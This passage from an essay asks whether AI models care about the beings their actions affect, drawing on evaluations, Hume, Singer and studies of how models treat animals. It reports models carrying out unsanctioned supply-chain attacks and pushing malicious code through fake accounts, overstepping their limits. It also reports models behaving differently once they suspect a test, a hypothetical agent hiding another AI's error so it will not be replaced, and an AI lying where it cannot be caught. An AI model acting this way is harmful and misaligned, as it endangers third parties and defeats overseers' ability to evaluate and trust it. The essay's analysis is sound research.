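| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult. A more capable model with the same inclinations might attack. OpenAI's later models did attack more often, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also reports.

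The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but their outputs also mentioned more often that they might be undergoing a test. This happened in only 2 per cent of Mythos 5's runs. AISI could not tell whether the newer models had improved or had recognised the test and behaved accordingly. Anthropic investigated similar incidents of its own, found that biased reasoning had declined in successive models, and thought that changes in training were responsible. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement between the two organisations. Both could be partly right, since the same training might improve a model's conduct and make it better at spotting tests.

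A different suspicion, that nothing in the scenario is real, can make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might be more careful if it believed that a real person was involved. Still, its instructions ruled out these attacks even inside a simulation. Mythos 5's mistake about the maintainer also shows that a model can be wrong to believe that nothing is real, so its actions could still hurt someone.

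### Why conduct doesn't settle whether a model cares

One clear case in tests like these is enough to show that a model will do something harmful under particular conditions. The tests can also estimate how often it does so and identify which changes to its instructions make a difference. Showing that a model *won't* do harm is much harder, because no set of tests covers every situation and a model that recognises the test may behave differently outside it.

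If Mythos 5 had been acting out of concern for the maintainer, learning that the maintainer was real should have changed what it did. That information made no difference, while a direct order not to attack usually stopped the model. This is evidence that, in this situation, the model responded more to instructions than to the person it was about to harm, but it doesn't prove that the model has no concern for anyone. People who love their children sometimes drive them home drunk, using bad arguments of their own to convince themselves it will be fine.

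Good conduct is equally ambiguous. In one run, Opus 5 rejected an attack as "categorically out of scope and not something I will do". "Out of scope" refers to the rules of the exercise, and nothing in the quote mentions the maintainer it would have harmed. A model that reliably followed the rules would have left the maintainer alone whether or not it cared about them. If a newer model holds back only because it suspects a test, it is like the nurse who stays with a frightened patient because an inspector is watching.

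Asking a language model whether it cares doesn't help much either. When a stranger comforts a crying child, we usually assume the kind words come from concern, because we know from experience what tends to make us say such things. A language model learned those words from people who meant them, and raters then rewarded it for using them well, so it would probably produce much the same words whether it cared or not.

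## Whether concern would reach beings outside the designer's group

A machine that reliably protected others, whether or not it cared about them, would need a way to tell whom to protect. Its designer might want it to protect the company that owns it, the people who use it, a nation, all human beings, every creature that can feel, or other AIs. This choice can greatly change what the machine does, even if nothing else about it changes.

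### One rule and six groups

Suppose an AI agent handles sales for a fishing company, which sells part of its catch to customers through an app and the rest to wholesalers. The agent discovers that the fish in the company's freezers contain a dangerous amount of mercury. Another AI, which inspects fish at the processing plant, should have noticed this but didn't. The agent's main rule is "protect members".

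| Members | What the agent might do |
|---|---|
| The company | Sell the fish, if it thinks nobody will trace any illness back to them |
| The app's users | Warn and refund the users, and sell the remaining fish to wholesalers |
| The nation | Withdraw the fish at home and export them |
| Humanity | Withdraw the fish everywhere and sell them as pet food |
| All sentient beings | Destroy the fish, and question whether the company should catch any more |
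| Other AIs | Hide the inspection program's mistake so that its owner won't replace it |

The agent that exports the fish may care about the members of its group as much as the agent that destroys the fish does, but its group is smaller. Strong concern for insiders therefore doesn't guarantee that outsiders will be treated decently. In Choi and Bowles's simulations, such concern evolved together with hostility to outsiders.

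Concern for a wider group can be worse for the people who rely on the agent. An agent that gave its user's interests the same weight as everybody else's might donate the user's savings to famine relief. People usually combine special duties to a few with a minimum standard for everyone. A lawyer, for example, argues only for her client but may not forge evidence against the other side. A designer would probably want a similar combination, and would have to specify both whom the agent works for and whom it must not harm.

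### Leaving out too many or including too much

Byrnes worries that an AI's moral circle might leave out beings that matter, as slave owners' did, or include things that don't. *Social drives 1* illustrates the second error with a person who tries to improve the welfare of teddy bears and with Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA. Byrnes has no opinion on whether insects can feel, but he thinks that if they can't, people who campaign for them are wasting their time and money.

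The inborn detectors in Byrnes's proposed brain circuit reliably lead people to care about their families and not about bacteria, but people differ about the cases in between. Someone who has always thought of bees as little machines may read a blog post, or notice that his friends care about bees, and start to care about them too. Because the detectors don't settle these cases, an engineer who copied them into a machine couldn't be sure which beings it would come to care about.

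In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes leans towards building AI to care about people and not animals. How well animals fared would then depend on what people wanted for them, and he thinks people mostly want animals treated well when this requires no sacrifice. But treating animals well often does require sacrifice. People slaughter more than 70 billion farmed animals a year (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, *Speciesism in AI*, 2025), and many of these animals live in overcrowded factory farms. An AI that adopted its owners' view of animals would presumably help run these farms.

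Byrnes's side also has a serious argument. By a common estimate, about 10 quintillion insects are alive at any time, or more than a billion for every person. If a powerful AI gave each insect a millionth of the weight it gave a person, insects would together count for over a thousand times as much as humanity. That would be a disaster for people if insects feel nothing, and people might still fare badly if insects do feel. To reduce the danger of wrongly including or excluding insects, a designer could have the AI avoid cruelty to anything that might feel, without making it responsible for maximising the welfare of all such beings.

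### Hume's weaker creatures

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume asked what the strong owe to those they could safely mistreat. He argued that justice exists only because it is useful. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would bother with property. If people loved their neighbours as much as themselves, they would not need binding promises. Real people are somewhere in between, since they favour themselves and their friends but can learn that they do better under fair rules.

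Hume then imagined a rational species that lives among us but is so weak in body and mind that it can't resist us or make us feel its resentment, whatever we do to it. He thought the "laws of humanity" would require us to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain us. They could own nothing, and would keep what they had only as long as we let them.

Hume thought this was plainly our position with regard to animals. He wrote that Europeans were tempted to imagine themselves equally far above the people they colonised, and threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". His example suggests that the laws of humanity, which were supposed to secure gentle treatment for the weak, may give them little protection.

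*Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac, 2015) explains why gentleness protects poorly. Hume thought we can sympathise with any creature that feels, but mostly act for those close to us. When a sufferer is distant, we can easily assume that someone closer will help. We also admire kindness without generally requiring it, except in special cases such as a parent's duty to a child. Those outside justice can be victims of cruelty, but they have no right to demand better treatment.

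If AI becomes much stronger than people, self-interest would give it little reason to cooperate with us, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where one player can't punish the other. We would have to depend on its kindness, and an agent like Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer would have none. Even a kind AI might act mainly for its own users and assume that other AIs were looking after everyone else.

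Hume suggests that rules of justice can spread from a family to a society, and then to other societies, as people find it useful to deal with one another. An AI that needed people to run power stations and chip factories would have a similar reason to keep its agreements with them, but only until robots could do the work.

Several AIs of similar strength might also need property rules among themselves, and might apply them to people, because exceptions would make everyone's property less secure. Hume's own example is discouraging here too, since European countries had strict property laws at home while their colonists took other people's land. But people have a big advantage over Hume's creatures, because we are building the stronger party and can, for now, influence what it wants.

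An AI might also learn from how we treat those weaker than ourselves. The philosopher Mathias Risse argues that the idea of human rights assumes that humans rank above other forms of life, and that machines with superior intellects, and perhaps superior morals, would call that ranking into question. Some people defend eating pigs on the grounds that humans are cleverer, and a superintelligence could use the same argument to justify harming humans. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* concludes that superintelligent machines would have to behave a lot better than we do, because people do terrible things to one another and to many other sentient creatures.

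### Keeping norms with no chance of getting caught

Hume's argument is about when rules are useful to the strong. An AI might also keep norms because it wanted to. Byrnes has gone back and forth on whether that motive would survive if the AI could break the norms without being caught. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents the argument as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

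The pessimist starts from Byrnes's own experience. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, and he can imagine this because it could happen. A far more powerful AI could devise lies that nobody had any chance of detecting, so it would never imagine getting caught, and nothing would hold it back. If it still wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it. On this view, the desire for approval produces cooperation only among beings strong enough to catch and shame one another.

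The optimist replies that people also try to live up to what Jesus, or even a cartoon character, would think of them, without trying to brainwash that figure. Byrnes also worries about getting caught in lies that the other person wouldn't much mind, but he is hardly bothered by disagreeing publicly with people who will think less of him for it. He seems to be protecting his idea of himself as an honest person more than his reputation.

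The pessimist objects that this kind of pride needs occasional contact with real approval and disapproval, because people who are isolated or have unchecked power over others often start to behave in irrational or harmful ways. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that engineers might be able to find whatever makes people need this contact and adjust it in a machine.

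Byrnes concludes that some motives can withstand extreme differences in power, but only if they develop in the right way. A person may come to take pride in honesty because people he admires are honest, or because he hates being confused and loves working things out. Byrnes thinks the second source is more promising for AI. A machine that learned from approval would probably learn to *seem* honest first, because that is easier and earns the same approval.

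This is weak evidence for such an important conclusion, since it relies on the introspection of one man, who describes himself as unusually scrupulous, and on a politician who still had to win elections. Honesty is not enough to protect the weak, because a perfectly honest AI could announce that it was taking their land. Researchers could observe how a model acts when it has good reason to think nobody will find out. But the results are hard to interpret if the model suspects it is being tested, as the UK institute found with the successors to Mythos 5.

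### Can reasoning widen concern?

The philosopher Peter Singer gave a more hopeful argument in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Suppose a villager takes more than his share of the fish and has to defend himself to his neighbours. "It's good for me" won't persuade them, because any of them could say the same. He needs a reason that gives his interests no more weight than theirs. Once villagers argue this way, somebody can ask why the next village's interests count for less, and they have no better answer than he did. Singer thought the same reasoning eventually extends concern to every creature that can suffer. He compared it to an escalator, because people who step on can't tell in advance how far it will take them.

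If Singer is right, an AI that reasons well might come to care about more beings than its designer intended. But Singer's villager starts justifying himself because he has to live with his neighbours, and the masters of Hume's weak creatures don't have to justify themselves to anybody. An AI could also be consistent in a way that is much worse for us, because reasoning can show that two beings deserve equal treatment without showing that either deserves good treatment. An essay published by Oxford University Press (2015) imagines superintelligences, built to be friendly, that one day realise people don't matter and disregard them in pursuit of some higher purpose.

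Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give reasoning a smaller role in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that people developed a moral psychology that responds to conditions. When food is scarce, strangers bring disease, or other groups are likely to attack, people tend to restrict their concern to their own group. When they are safe and have institutions that let them trade and cooperate with outsiders, they can take arguments like Singer's seriously. This would help to explain why large movements against slavery and cruelty to animals are so recent, even though people have long been able to reason. On their account, concern can also shrink again when conditions get worse, or when a politician convinces people that they have.

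An AI didn't evolve to fear strangers, so it may not share the human tendency to care less about outsiders when threatened. It could still learn this tendency from human writing, which contains many arguments for putting one's own side first in a crisis, or from training in which teams of agents compete for survival. Experimenters could test for it by giving agents the same arguments for helping outsiders while varying how threatened the agents' own group appears to be.

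Singer thinks reasoning can discover who counts, but Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, thinks we choose what place AI has in our moral system. She defines ethics as the behaviours that maintain a society. She argues that because people design both their moral systems and their machines, nothing about AI requires us to treat it as a moral agent or a moral patient. She accepts that we could build machines that deserved moral concern, but thinks it would be wrong to do so. Such machines might suffer, fear being switched off or compete with us for resources, and companies could blame them for harm the companies caused. She would rather we built machines to which we owe nothing, and left responsibility with the people who make and operate them.

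Bryson's advice would prevent a lot of trouble if developers followed it and could tell which designs might suffer. Balkenius and colleagues' proposal to give robots needs and emotions seems to be what she warns against. But if a company still built a machine that suffered, leaving it out of our moral system would not reduce its suffering. Her definition is also uncomfortable for people as the weaker party, because a society of AIs could maintain itself by rules that gave humans no standing, and those rules would count as its ethics.

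### The moral circles people draw

To measure how far people's concern extends, Crimston and colleagues (2016) asked participants to place 30 entities, including relatives, foreigners, fish, trees and murderers, in an inner circle of concern, an outer circle, the fringes or outside. Each entity scores from 3 for the inner circle to 0 for outside, so the total can range from 0 to 90. People with higher scores volunteered more and were more willing to say that they would give up their lives for outsiders, or even for animals and plants.

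People tended to place the murderers far from the centre of their moral circles, though murderers can suffer as much as anyone. People's moral concern therefore depends both on how others behave and on what they can feel. A machine that copied this pattern might stop protecting anyone it judged to have broken a norm, which would make its mistakes about guilt much more dangerous.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports that people usually exclude AIs from their moral circle, although they express some concern for AIs' welfare and rights. They tend to see systems such as ChatGPT more as moral agents than as moral patients, so they may be more willing to blame a chatbot than to protect it. Their concern increases when a description emphasises that an AI is humanlike, helpful, autonomous or able to have experiences. A company could exploit this by giving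 its product a sad face, encouraging the error that Byrnes thinks Lemoine made.

In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient. Thirty-eight per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, but 69 per cent supported a ban on building it. Many people evidently agree with Bryson that we should avoid making machines that could have a claim on us, and some of them would still grant that claim if such machines were made.

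### How language models treat animals

Language models provide a partial test of whether concern extends beyond the designer's group, because developers train them mainly to serve people. Jotautaitė and colleagues gave 17 models 1,003 statements that express *speciesism*, or discrimination based on species, such as a remark about how soft and durable a pigskin jacket is. On average, the models classified 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist but only 34 per cent as morally wrong. They classified 49 per cent of the statements about fur as wrong and 28 per cent of those about meat, much as one would expect from Western opinion.

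When four of the models had to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating an animal, they nearly always refused if it was a cat, dog or dolphin, but usually complied if it was a pig, cow or chicken. A pig is no less able to suffer than a dog, so the models seem to have learned our habits rather than a principle about suffering.

In the same study, seven models chose which of two sinking boats to save. They nearly always saved one person over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than adults or children showed. But the models were indifferent between a human and a chimpanzee with equal mental abilities, whereas people still favoured the human. When the chimpanzee had greater mental abilities, five of the seven models favoured it.

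Jotautaitė and colleagues suggest that the models may care less about species than about mental ability. They are right to be tentative, because the question itself drew attention to ability and might have led the models to rely on it. An AI that did rank beings by mental ability would benefit chimpanzees, but it would be worrying for people because it would rank them below any machine more intelligent than they are.

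These tests asked models for opinions, whereas Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, had ten models book outings for customers who never mentioned animals. One customer wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the agent could choose a bullfight, a flamenco show or several other activities. On average, 65 per cent of the options involved no animal exploitation, so an agent choosing at random would avoid it 65 per cent of the time.

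None of the models did better than that. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest with 64.7 per cent, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 scored 19 per cent. But the researchers had made the harmful option the closest match to the request, so an agent whose only goal was to please the customer would book it. The low scores therefore show indifference at most. Nobody has tested what human travel agents would book, and tourists often say in surveys that they worry about animals but still buy elephant rides.

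Brazilek and colleagues then told the models they worked for a company that favours trips that are good for "the people, animals, and places" involved, without saying which trips to avoid. All ten models improved, by 17 to 77 percentage points, and Opus 4.8 reached 94 per cent. The models could evidently tell which activities harm animals, but most didn't act on this until an employer seemed to want them to. This makes their concern for animals look more like obedience than caring, although a person who had booked bullfights for years might also stop after joining a more ethical firm.

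The models were also inconsistent about similar activities. They avoided exploitation 83 per cent of the time when the harmful option was swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii, but only 1 per cent when it was a marine park in Orlando. Across the 13 scenarios, they avoided exploitation more often where more of the public discussion of an activity was about animal welfare (correlation 0.58). Thirteen scenarios are too few to settle the matter, but it looks as though models account for animals' interests mainly where people have already raised concerns about them. A model that learned which beings to consider in this way would be slow to include any that people had overlooked.

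### A preference for AI-written text

Models might also come to favour other AIs. Laurito and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between products, scientific papers and films from short descriptions, some written by people and others by language models. The models tended to choose the items another model had described, and did so more often than a small group of human judges. This suggests that the AI-written descriptions weren't simply better, at least by human standards.

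The models in Laurito and colleagues' experiment may just prefer a familiar style, so the experiment doesn't show that they regard one another as members of a group. The effect on people could be much the same in either case. If employers use language models to sort job applications, applicants who write their own letters could lose out to those who let a model do it, even if no model intends to discriminate.

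### Whom developers tell their models to consider

Developers' published principles give some protection to people who aren't users. OpenAI's Model Spec starts from the company's aim of benefiting all of humanity and limits what a user can ask a model to do to others. Anthropic's January 2026 version of Claude's Constitution tells Claude to care about the people its actions affect as well as those it works for. If Claude negotiates for a user, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but should not represent their interests. Under both documents, a model's duties resemble a lawyer's, with special duties to the client and minimum duties to everyone else.

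The two companies differ more about non-humans. Claude's Constitution lists the welfare of non-human beings that matter morally among many things to weigh, but doesn't specify how much weight they should get. It also treats Claude's moral status as an open question. The Model Spec's stated aim concerns people, and it instructs models not to make confident claims about whether they are conscious. According to Brazilek and colleagues, the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also mentions risks to non-human welfare, but doesn't require developers to use any particular test.

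A sentence in a list probably has little effect when a customer wants to see a bullfight. In Brazilek and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 avoided animal exploitation more often than the other models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same developer, did so no more than 40 per cent of the time. Both avoided it far more often when the travel company's instructions mentioned animals, so the animals' treatment depended heavily on which business was using the model.
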